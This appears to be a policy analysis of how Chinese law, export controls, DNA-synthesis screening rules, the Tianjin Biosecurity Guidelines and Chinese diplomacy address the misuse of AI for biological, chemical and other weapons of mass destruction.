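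On 1 December 2024, the State Council's Regulations on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items replaced its four earlier sets of dual-use export rules, one each for nuclear items, missiles, biological items and chemicals. The new regulations came with a single control list arranged by industry, so microorganisms and toxins now share a category with chemicals and special materials.

The four older sets of rules were still in force when TC260 released Framework 1.0. The Framework's WMD item lists the same four weapons as those rules and uses their term "dual-use items". Two of its four verbs, "design" and "use", also appear in the Export Control Law. The drafters may just have used a familiar official phrase, but the wording is much closer to export-control law than to criminal law, which covers radioactive substances and does not include missiles in this group. Framework 2.0 kept the export-control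 list of weapons even though it made terrorists the actors.

An exporter needs a licence for anything on the list and must provide documents showing who will use the item and for what. Article 12 of the Export Control Law also requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that it might be used for WMD, for terrorism or against China's national security. A Chinese company that supplied a customised model to a foreign weapons programme could fall under this rule even though the model is not on any list. Exporting controlled items without a licence brings a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times the value of the illegal trade if it was worth at least 500,000 yuan.

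The catch-all is probably the strongest existing rule for an AI developer, and it covers proliferation by states as well as terrorists. It works poorly for open-weight models, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download has no specific customer whose end use it could check.

A second export system, based on the Foreign Trade Law, restricts technologies for wider economic and security reasons. In October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine, some of which concern pathogens (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register the listed technologies and give the recipient, the country and the intended use.

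Liu (2026) reports in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* that the draft would stop foreign buyers from acquiring platforms for gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. This is one of the few recent Chinese rules to cover a technique that worries biosecurity specialists. The draft restricts only foreign ownership, while the Biosecurity Law governs the technique's use inside China.

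In 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, which could harm China and humanity if 非国家行为体或恶意实体 ("non-state actors or malicious entities") obtained it. The spokesperson also called on countries to respond together to the 扩散和失控 ("proliferation and loss of control") of AI technology. The explanation mentions no biological, chemical or nuclear misuse of AI, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the 23 AI technologies relates to such misuse.

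The draft treats different ways of supplying a restricted model very differently:

- Foreign customers may use it through an app or an online interface without any export licence.
- A company that installs it on a foreign customer's own machines needs a licence.
- A company that releases it as open source gets an automatic licence, close to approval on filing.
- Technology that is already public is exempt.

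As far as weapons misuse is concerned, the first rule makes sense because the company still runs the model and can refuse a request. The third is harder to defend, since a public release gives every user the freedom that the licence for a private installation is meant to control. The ministry says its reason is to support open-source innovation. An automatic licence would at least record the release, but it wouldn't require anyone to test the model first.

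### The six questions applied

The table applies the six questions to each statute, with the Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations together.

| | Biosecurity Law | Criminal Law | Counter-Terrorism Law | Export Control Law and 2024 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weapon? | Biological | Poisons, radioactive substances, pathogens | Dangerous chemicals, nuclear and radioactive items, pathogens | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles |
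| Whose hands? | Anyone without a peaceful purpose; private individuals for listed items | Anyone who endangers public security; terrorists for some early steps | Terrorists | Foreign users, including states |
| Which step? | Development to use | Production to use; preparation if intent is proved | Handling and transport; spread of extremist content | Supply of goods, technology and services abroad |
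| What duty? | Make no weapons and help nobody make them; register listed items | Commit no such act | Mark and guard materials; remove and report content | Get a licence; check the end use |
| Who has it? | Everyone; laboratories and buyers | Everyone | Producers, importers, carriers, internet companies | Exporters |
| What penalty? | Fines and professional bans; otherwise criminal law | Prison, up to death | Mostly fines | Fines; criminal law in serious cases |

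In every column, the statutes specify a duty, who bears it and the penalty for breaching it, all of which TC260's risk passages leave out. The statutes also distinguish better between weapons, giving pathogen laboratories and missile exporters entirely different obligations.

TC260's texts are more specific than the statutes about people learning dangerous knowledge, but prosecutors cannot enforce them. The statutes are precise only about acquiring a material, exporting a technology or acting on a provable intention. A regulator could connect the two fairly easily by adding a model, or a measured level of model ability, to one of the lists that the Biosecurity Law already calls for, but would still need a test to decide which models belong there.

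### Whether DNA suppliers must screen

Someone who wants a pathogen may not need to steal one, because companies make DNA to order and a skilled biologist can assemble the pieces into a gene or, for some viruses, a whole genome. Wang and colleagues describe three steps a supplier can take to screen orders. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, checks the customer's identity and purpose if it finds a match, and holds and reports the order if doubts remain.

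Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no national law clearly required DNA suppliers or makers of synthesis machines to screen customers and orders. No Chinese rule since then is known to have changed that. Wang and colleagues argue that screening would help companies meet their existing general duties under the Biosecurity Law to identify risks in their own work and keep listed items traceable. A supplier could reasonably answer that the law doesn't require it to use this method.

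Export controls partly fill this gap. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* finds that in most jurisdictions regulators can punish a supplier only for shipping dangerous sequences abroad without a licence. Where China's system works this way, a Chinese supplier has a stronger legal reason to examine a foreign order than a domestic one. That priority makes sense if the government's main concern is foreign weapons programmes, but it is poorly suited to stopping extremists at home.

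Some companies screen orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, requires its roughly 40 members to do so. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. A customer turned away by one supplier can therefore try many others.

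The United States made screening compulsory for part of its synthetic DNA market on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days.

The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomed the requirement but said it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), so a buyer could order shorter pieces from several suppliers. It also exempts researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover machines already in use. Even with these gaps, it is firmer than any requirement Chinese suppliers are known to have for domestic customers.

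China could not copy the American system unchanged. Wang and colleagues explain that existing screening platforms build in US export restrictions, so a Chinese supplier using one might refuse customers because the US government had listed them. It is also unclear whether Chinese customers' orders are "important data", which would need a security assessment before leaving the country. Wang and colleagues want China to build its own databases, software and platform, and to help write international standards. That would deal with the legal conflict, but separate national databases would make it easier for a sequence to pass in one country after failing in another.

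Screening also has the same weakness as other list-based controls, because the software can recognise only sequences that resemble something in its database. It also often flags harmless genes, which a specialist then has to check. Wang and colleagues therefore want it used alongside other controls.

### A worked example: one user and a downloaded model

A person in China could download a Chinese company's open-weight model and ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen. The model would run on the person's own computer, so no company would see the conversation.

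Chinese law applies only in limited ways to a user who just asks an AI questions. If he is planning a terrorist attack, he is already committing the offence of preparing for one, and if he is planning an ordinary murder, the general rule on preparation may apply. Prosecutors would need evidence of the plan, such as messages to an accomplice or the chat records on his computer, and the police would first need a reason to look for it. If he is only curious, no offence clearly applies, however alarming his questions are.

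The law treats him differently once he acts. As a private person, he may not buy listed biological materials or equipment, or do any pathogen experiment. Officials can fine him up to 1 million yuan without proving a motive. If he obtains a pathogen illegally and endangers the public, he faces prison under Article 125. These rules apply whether or not he used AI.

A seller who knows that the buyer wants a weapon would be helping him obtain one, which Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law forbids, and could be tried as his accomplice. Trading illegally in pathogens is a crime in itself. The law does less to restrain a seller who doesn't know the buyer's purpose. The Biosecurity Law's fine for unregistered or private purchases of listed items falls on the buyer, and a seller of unlisted DNA fragments or ordinary laboratory equipment has no clear duty to ask what they are for.

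The developer could be in breach of Article 61 if publishing the model counts as assisting someone "in any way". This reading is possible, but it would also cover the publisher of a virology textbook, and no known Chinese case supports it. Under the Criminal Law, accomplices must share an intention, and the offence of providing technical support requires knowledge of the crime. A developer that released a general-purpose model to the public neither shares a user's criminal intention nor knows of the crime.

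The generative AI rules don't clearly apply, because the man isn't using a public service, and TC260's advice on training data isn't binding. A developer would break no clear rule by publishing the model, even if its own tests had shown that the model could help with this pathogen. But the company would have needed an export licence if it had sold the model directly to a foreign buyer and should have known that the buyer wanted it for weapons.

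A Chinese hosting site that finds illegal content must remove it, keep records and report it. A site that ignores a regulator's order to do so can face criminal charges if the consequences are serious. These rules are easy to apply to a post or a video, which an official can read or watch. A file of model weights contains billions of numbers and no readable instructions. Nobody has settled whether such a file counts as prohibited information because of what the model might output when prompted. If someone had uploaded a version with the refusals removed and advertised it for making weapons, the advertisement would give the authorities a much easier case.

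The Chinese authorities could block access to a foreign site, but the man already has his copy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed in the same Tsinghua report that open-source developers have a continuing duty to supervise the models they release. Such a duty might get a dangerous version taken down before more people download it.

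## The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are ten voluntary principles that China has been asking BWC members to endorse since 2021. They apply at an earlier stage than most of China's statutes, when trained biologists decide what to study, whom to teach and what to publish. The Guidelines don't mention AI, but some of the principles are broad enough to cover biologists who build or publish AI models.

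### How the text came about

BWC members agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct deserved support, but ten years later biologists still had no commonly accepted one. Scholars at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted a model code, which China and Pakistan submitted to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference in 2016. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China also proposed an export control regime for biology at that conference, a measure against proliferation.

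The name dates from a June 2018 workshop that China and the BWC's secretariat held in Tianjin. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) recall in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat who had chaired BWC meetings, suggested naming the proposal after the city.

Tianjin University wrote the final text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American university centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 science academies. According to Zhao's *Building up the defense line* (*Beijing Review*, 2022), the two organisations approached the university at the end of 2020 and proposed writing the guidelines together. The three drafted the text in early 2021, in contact with both the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

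The drafters discussed their drafts with outside scientists at two online workshops. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* reports that 21 experts from 15 countries attended the first. When China (2021) sent the finished text to the UN Secretary-General that September, it mentioned scientists from 21 countries, perhaps because it also counted people the drafters had consulted elsewhere.

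The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of academies, endorsed the Guidelines in July 2021. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* credits the network's coordinator, Peter McGrath, with a key role in drafting and editing them, so the endorsement was not an independent review. It is better understood as a promise to promote the text among the academies.

A month later, China and Pakistan submitted the Guidelines to BWC members in a working paper, *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021). The two countries asked the next review conference to endorse the Guidelines, and to have members share their experience of spreading them and report the results to the following review conference.

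The timing was awkward because, as Bugos (2021) notes in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*, US intelligence agencies had just published a summary of their divided views on the origin of Covid-19. Earlier that year, the State Department had also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. The department still called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's decision to take the text to the BWC.

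### The ten principles

The Guidelines define a scientist broadly, as anyone whose work includes biological science. The definition covers people in companies as well as universities, and includes those who fund, teach, manage, publish or oversee research. The principles are as follows:

1. **Ethical standards.** Scientists should respect human life and social ethics, use biology for peaceful purposes, and guard against malicious uses, including those that harm the environment.
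2. **Laws and norms.** They should know and obey the relevant national and international rules, including the ban on biological weapons. The drafters also encourage them to help improve legislation.
3. **Responsible conduct of research.** They should act with integrity and be aware that their work could help someone develop a weapon. Someone should also prevent the misuse of biological "products, data, expertise, or equipment", but the sentence doesn't specify who.
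4. **Respect for research participants.** They should protect the welfare of the people and animals they study. This is ordinary research ethics and has the least to do with weapons.
5. **Research process management.** They should consider biosecurity at every stage of a project. Together with their institutions, they should set up oversight and working rules to prevent and respond to risks.
6. **Education and training.** Scientists and their professional associations should keep the field well trained in the relevant rules, with regular ethics training and advice from social scientists.
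7. **Dissemination of findings.** Scientists and journals should balance the benefits of publishing a result against the harm that somebody could do with it.
8. **Public engagement.** Scientists should explain the benefits and risks of biology to the public, correct misunderstandings, and work together to prevent the misuse of biological knowledge and tools.
9. **Role of institutions.** Research organisations, funders and regulators should ensure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment or facilities for harmful purposes. They should also have ways to monitor and reduce risks, and a training system.
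10. **International cooperation.** Scientists and institutions should work with foreign colleagues on peaceful research, share good practice, and offer expert help when a biological threat arises.

The Tianjin guidelines omit two rules found in older texts. One is in the academies' 2005 biosecurity statement, which *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes: scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences. The Tianjin guidelines used that statement as one of their models, but ask only that scientists guard against misuse.

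The Tianjin Guidelines also lack a duty to report, so a technician who suspects a colleague has no instruction to tell anyone. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a review of eight earlier codes, lists reporting and documenting risks among the rules those codes propose. *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* describes a separate element on reporting misuse in Malaysia's 2015 draft code. The drafters of the Tianjin Guidelines meant the text as a basis for institutions' own codes, so an institution could add a reporting rule when it writes one.

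### How specific they are

The Guidelines cover only biological weapons, not chemical or nuclear weapons or missiles. They don't specify who should be kept from obtaining the weapons. The preamble warns of the "development and proliferation of biological weapons", and the principles mention malicious purposes but not terrorists, amateurs or states. Their scope is therefore wider than that of TC260's 2025 passage on extremists, but they give a laboratory no indication of whom to look out for.

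The principles in the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines cover a project from planning to publication, so they address learning and design better than most Chinese statutes do. The Guidelines also clearly apply to a biologist who designs a virus entirely on a computer, while the Biosecurity Law may not.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines assign duties to named groups, but most of the duties are to be aware of a risk or to weigh it against a benefit. An outsider could check whether a university holds regular ethics training, but would find it much harder to check whether a researcher "considered" biosecurity. None of the principles includes a threshold at which a project should stop.

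The Guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty for a breach. The preamble only encourages institutions to include "elements" of them in their own rules, so a university could adopt the principle on public engagement without the one on oversight. A breach would have consequences only if an employer, funder or journal had put the principle into a contract or policy.

### The dispute over endorsement

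The Guidelines had a lot of support before the Ninth Review Conference in late 2022. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that many states backed them at an expert meeting in 2021. Brazil had joined as a co-sponsor by April 2022, as shown by its joint paper with China and Pakistan, *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). North Macedonia joined later.

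During the conference, the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored an event on the Guidelines. Delegates from Brazil, Pakistan, the Philippines, Cuba and Russia spoke in favour of endorsing them, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS experts attend BWC 9th Review Conference*. The United States also wanted the conference to endorse them.

The BWC's Ninth Review Conference did not endorse the Guidelines. Its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) mentions them only in an annex, as the title of a working paper. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), by an observer who has followed BWC meetings since 2006, lists the proposed endorsement among several widely supported proposals that negotiators removed while trying to reach consensus.

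The account doesn't name any state that objected to the Guidelines. Much of the dispute was about Russia's allegations of weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and members couldn't agree on the political declaration that such a conference normally produces. The failure in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that any government disliked the principles.

The conference did set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and the Guidelines have been in its draft report. The proposed wording has become weaker over time:

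| Date | Proposed wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | The conference should "endorse" the Guidelines | Negotiators dropped it |
| October 2025 | States "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use" | The United States rejected a paragraph naming only these guidelines |
| August 2026 | States "acknowledge" them | The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran preferred "take note" |

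The October wording comes from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes the American position that December as an example of domestic political change altering what a country supports in Geneva. The stated objection was that the paragraph mentioned no other guidelines. Adding some, such as a code from another region, would have easily fixed this.

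By August 2026 the United States wanted to delete the whole sentence. Russia disagreed, and China replied that it could accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The report doesn't explain why the United States or Iran took their positions.

The Guidelines' name may be part of the problem. Zhao presents them as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions", although an American centre co-wrote them. Presenting them this way makes them more valuable to Beijing as a diplomatic success, but harder for a US administration to support, than the same ten principles would be under a neutral name.

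The working group meets for the last time from 7 to 11 December 2026 and reports to the next review conference, due in 2027. It also decides by consensus, so the United States can keep the sentence out. An endorsement would mainly encourage governments and scientific bodies to use the Guidelines, which would remain non-binding.

Chinese diplomats continue to promote the text. In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged everyone concerned to draw on the Guidelines, which it described as "adopted in July 2021". The academies endorsed the Guidelines that month, but a reader could wrongly take "adopted" to mean that governments had adopted them.

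### Whether anyone uses them

The Guidelines are available in six languages. An article published by the InterAcademy Partnership reports that the Partnership and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology have sent them to their members. Tianjin University describes the Guidelines as a high-level principle within a global framework for managing biological risks and dual-use research.

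There is much less evidence of adoption. No published count is known of the universities, companies or funders, in China or elsewhere, that have rewritten their codes to include the principles. No known Chinese rule requires laboratories to adopt them. Studying whether adoption changes researchers' behavior would be harder than counting adopters, because a study would have to compare similar laboratories with and without the code, and what the code aims to prevent is very rare.

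The second half of China and Pakistan's 2021 request might have produced some of the missing information. If members had agreed to exchange experience and report to the 2027 conference, there would at least be a list of what governments had done to spread the text. This practical proposal would probably have been more useful, but the dispute over the word "endorse" has drawn more attention.

Supporters point to the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar code for chemists that the OPCW commissioned in 2015. According to the article published by the IAP, major chemistry associations adopted the Hague text and used it in professional training, partly because the OPCW backed it. The BWC has only a small secretariat, so even a full endorsement would put much less staff and money behind the Tianjin Guidelines. Adoption and use in training also don't necessarily mean that chemists acted differently.

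### How far the Guidelines cover AI

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines never mention artificial intelligence, computation, software or models. They were completed in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI chatbots widely known. Whether they cover AI depends on how people interpret their general terms.

The case is strongest for biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Their developers usually do biological science, so they meet the definition of a scientist even if they never enter a laboratory. The duty to consider biosecurity at all stages of research would apply when they choose training data, test the model and decide how to release it. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data.

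The principle on responsible conduct lists data and expertise among the things people could misuse. A collection of viral genomes is clearly biological data. A trained model fits less obviously, but it arguably contains expertise, since it lets a user do something that used to take years of training. The most suitable wording is in the principle on public engagement, where an AI developer is unlikely to look for guidance. That principle tells scientists to prevent the misuse of biological "knowledge, tools, and technologies".

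The principle on dissemination would apply to publishing model weights, since this most resembles publishing a paper. But the principle was evidently written for journals. Someone who reads a paper on a pathogen must still understand it and work out how to use it, while a model does part of that work for its user.

Suppose a university laboratory has built a model that designs viral proteins for vaccines and wants to release the weights. Under the Guidelines, the researchers should have considered misuse before training the model, and the university should have a body that reviews such projects. Before release, they should weigh the benefit to vaccine research against the risk that someone would use the model to make a virus more dangerous. The Guidelines don't specify how much risk is too much, so one laboratory could publish everything, another could restrict access to vetted users, and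 both could reasonably claim to have followed them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tried to supply a threshold by proposing yellow and red lines.

The Tianjin Guidelines mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. An engineer who trains one on internet text isn't doing biological science, even if the chatbot can answer graduate-level questions in virology. The guidelines would cover a biologist whom the company hires to test the model, and a funder of biological research that paid for the work, but they might not cover the people who decide whether to release the model. This gap is significant because general-purpose models are the most likely to help a novice.

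### What the drafters now propose for AI

Two of the three organisations behind the Guidelines have since supported a more detailed text on AI. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of an unofficial dialogue between experts from 13 countries, including China, the United States and Russia. INHR is based in Geneva, and CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank. A working group on AI and biology first met in May 2024 and continued through 2025.

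Fifteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins centre, Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The InterAcademy Partnership is not on the list, and CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents. The participants took part as individuals, so Chinese support for the text doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

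The preamble warns of AI "significantly lowering barriers to design, synthesize, acquire, and use biological weapons". TC260's Framework 1.0 uses the same four verbs in the same order and lists the same three security risks. The preamble very probably borrows from it but omits its reference to non-experts, so the warning also covers trained people.

The 20 recommendations go well beyond the Guidelines, which a footnote cites as a useful precedent for codes of conduct. Governments should:

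- set standards for testing highly capable models before release, with thresholds based on what a model can do;
- consider a biosecurity risk assessment *before* anyone develops a biological model;
- build their own capacity for red teaming, but avoid confirming a danger in the laboratory if that could create a dangerous organism;
- test models together with the robots and software they work with, as well as singly;
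- consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data;
- require DNA suppliers and makers of desktop synthesis machines to screen orders, possibly with checks on customers.

The recommendations cover both general-purpose and biological models, which also fills the gap on chatbots. They twice mention support for counter-terrorism, and they include a stronger BWC with expert advice on AI, so they combine measures from the terrorism and proliferation framings. The recommendation on open weights is only that governments consider when limits might be appropriate.

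Surprisingly, the endorsers also ask governments to consider mandates where competition between companies prevents voluntary good practice from spreading. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres wrote a voluntary code for biologists in 2021, but they evidently don't expect one to be enough for AI companies. The difference makes sense, because a university loses little by holding an ethics course, while a company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

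The recommendations are still advice to governments from private and academic bodies. They set no numerical threshold, and no government is known to have adopted them as a package.

### Do codes of conduct work?

Wang, Song and Zhang argue that law enforcement alone can no longer control biological risks, because the technology is spreading to so many people. Scientists are closest to the work and can notice dangers years before legislators do. A shared code gives them a common vocabulary for these dangers and a reason to raise them. A junior researcher who is uneasy about an experiment can cite the code to a supervisor, and a journal editor can cite it to an author.

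This argument is most convincing for people who mean no harm. Training could influence a biologist who publishes a risky method because it never occurred to her that anyone would misuse it, or a computer scientist who moves into biology and uploads a model out of habit, as people in his old field do. Such mistakes may well be far more common than malice, and they can give a capability to someone malicious.

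Advocates of self-governance often cite a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the dangers of the new techniques for combining DNA. *Pathogen Security* recounts how the conference led to guidelines from a committee of the US National Institutes of Health. The guidelines forbade some experiments and were easy to update, and institutions that didn't have to follow them adopted them too. The review credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early.

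The Asilomar precedent is weaker support for the Tianjin Guidelines than it appears. The American rules that followed Asilomar applied to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received federal money for it, so a laboratory that ignored them put federal funding at risk. They also specified particular experiments, which the Tianjin principles do not.

A code of conduct doesn't bind people who mean harm. Ethical standards won't deter a terrorist, and a novice using a downloaded chatbot isn't a scientist and has probably never heard of the Tianjin Guidelines. A state weapons programme employs trained biologists, but its managers can tell them that the work is defensive, and the principle on obeying domestic law doesn't help them if the government itself is giving the orders. That principle also mentions international bans, so a scientist who suspected that the work was offensive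 could cite it, but would have nobody safe to report to.

Insiders are a harder case. Someone who works in a laboratory and plans to misuse it will ignore the code, but colleagues might follow it, and they are often the only people able to notice odd orders or unexplained work at night. A code could help a great deal if it specified what they should report and protected them when they did. The lack of a reporting duty is therefore a more serious weakness in the Tianjin text than the lack of a penalty, since a penalty would hardly deter someone prepared to commit mass murder.

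Few supporters claim that a code is enough by itself. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* treats codes as one layer of prevention, alongside physical security, training, management standards and national law. China presents the Guidelines as a supplement to the BWC and also wants a verification mechanism for the treaty.

Chinese funding agencies could strengthen the Guidelines without waiting for agreement in Geneva. They could require grant holders to follow a code based on the Guidelines and to report suspected misuse, and ask anyone releasing a biological AI model to file a short risk assessment first. Research funding would then depend on following the principles, as it did under the American DNA rules, but private AI companies that take no grants would not be covered.

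## What China says abroad about AI and these weapons

Chinese diplomats have warned since 2023 that terrorists could misuse AI, but they rarely connect the warning to a particular weapon. The main exception is a 2025 white paper that links AI to dual-use chemicals. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry about AI and biological weapons in September 2026, the spokesperson's reply mentioned neither biology nor weapons. The published outcomes of China's AI talks with the United States don't mention such misuse either.

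Some of this vagueness is ordinary diplomatic style, and some probably comes from China's older positions on inspections under the BWC and on Western export controls.

### Misusers without a weapon

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In it, China calls on governments to act together against the misuse of AI by "恐怖主义、极端势力和跨国有组织犯罪集团" ("terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups"). This list is wider than Framework 2.0's, because it would cover a gang that wants a poison for extortion. But it covers only non-state actors, and it leaves out the reckless amateur, whom Framework 1.0 could include.

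In the next sentence, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible about military AI. The Initiative therefore treats misuse as something terrorists and criminals do, and military applications as something governments should handle with care. A state that used AI to build a secret biological weapon would not fit neatly into either category.

The Initiative does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so it is unclear whether its drafters had nerve agents, recruitment videos or online fraud in mind. Its phrase for misuse, 滥用恶用 ("abuse and malicious use"), has become a stock expression that also appears in Framework 3.0 and the foreign ministry's statements, usually without the Initiative's list of misusers.

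China released its next large text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists its safety provisions, which include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information on threats, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and systems for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. None of the listed provisions specifies a weapon or who might misuse AI.

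The plan is still more practical than the Initiative. Countries that recognised each other's tests would first have to agree on what to test, including whether to ask questions about pathogens. The tracing provision resembles TC260's measure on end use, which TC260 had tied explicitly to WMD. But Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government. It finds the next steps unclear because China has not publicly identified a government body to carry out the plan.

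Yu Xiaohui, an adviser who heads CAICT, was more direct at the same conference, warning in a session on safety that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT helps to write standards, so his remark suggests that people close to policy take the danger seriously. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, called only in general terms for AI that humans always control, at least in the official summary of his speech.

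On 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. According to Concordia AI's summary, he urged major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and to cooperate against misuse of AI by terrorist or criminal groups. Autonomous weapons are the only weapons mentioned in the summary, and they come up in connection with states, not terrorists.

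The omission is more noticeable because TC260 had published Framework 2.0, with its passage on extremists and weapons knowledge, that same month. The Security Council was also an obvious place to raise the subject, since it had passed Resolution 1540. Ma may have decided that a short speech to a divided Council should stay general, or his speechwriters may not have read a technical committee's document.

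A more specific proposal would have had a poor reception anyway. At the same meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China wants the UN to lead on AI, so the United States would have objected to any Chinese plan to address the misuse of AI for WMD through the UN, whatever its details.

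### The white paper and dual-use chemicals

The State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. In it, the government describes the risks from the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent" and mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently held with the OPCW. The white paper appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

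The white paper also has sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, but none of them mentions dangers from AI. The omission from the biological section is odd, because most researchers who worry about AI and WMD worry about biology first. A pathogen can spread by itself, and its ingredients are comparatively easy to get. TC260 had already listed all four families of weapon twice by the time the white paper came out.

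Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may just have wanted to show off the OPCW workshop, since other Chinese bodies have referred to AI risks in biology and the nuclear field. This seems right, because China had an event with an international organisation to report for chemistry, while the BWC has no comparable organisation that could have hosted one for biology. If so, the white paper reflects which meetings China had held more than which weapons the government fears.

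The sentence on chemicals is also less specific than it looks. It mentions a type of weapon, or at least the materials for one, but not who might misuse them or what AI would do. A model could suggest a new toxic compound, help someone make a known one, or help a buyer get around a control list, and each would need a different safeguard. The sentence also assigns no duties to companies or ministries. Nobody would expect a white paper to set penalties, but the government could have announced a study or a set of tests.

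The white paper also says, in its discussion of military AI, that countries should "mitigate proliferation risks" associated with the technology. The surrounding text is about keeping weapon systems under human control and avoiding an arms race, so the phrase probably refers to the spread of AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones. It could also refer to AI that helps to spread older weapons, and a Chinese official could later cite it for either meaning.

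Officially sponsored experts went much further that same month. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, released a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with about 40 contributors. They warn that AI could be misused in the CBRN and missile fields and propose three measures missing from the government's own texts: joint restrictions on using AI in the sensitive parts of those fields, cross-border early warning based on shared testing tools, and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment.

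The sponsor, the CAC, also guides TC260's work, so the regulator has at least been presented with these ideas. But Concordia AI found that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address AI safety. It concluded that experts, not yet political leaders, were driving this discussion.

### A question about biological weapons

On 15 September 2026, the day after TC260 released Framework 3.0, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry two questions after its regular press conference (Beijing Daily, 2026). The reporter asked whether the ministry could say more about American technology executives' calls to slow down frontier AI, and how China assesses the risk that someone could use AI to make biological weapons.

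That month Anthropic had reported, for the first time, documented incidents of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on these weapons. The commentary also reports that Google had described a user who tried to produce a guide to making such a weapon.

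第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) prints the full reply by the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun. He noted the American executives' remarks and said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures for "防范失控" ("preventing loss of control"). He said China takes AI's "内生和衍生风险" ("inherent and derivative risks") very seriously and is improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to "防范滥用恶用" ("guard against abuse and malicious use"). He cited Framework 3.0 as evidence. He spent the last third of the reply on multilateralism, saying that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution by themselves and that the UN should be the main channel.

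Guo came closest to addressing the second question with the four characters 滥用恶用. In 2023 the same phrase referred to misuse by terrorists, extreme forces and criminal groups. In this reply, Guo did not say who might misuse AI or link the phrase to a weapon. He also did not say whether China thinks the risk is high or low, whether it is growing, whether the government has tested Chinese models for it, or what a developer should do about it.

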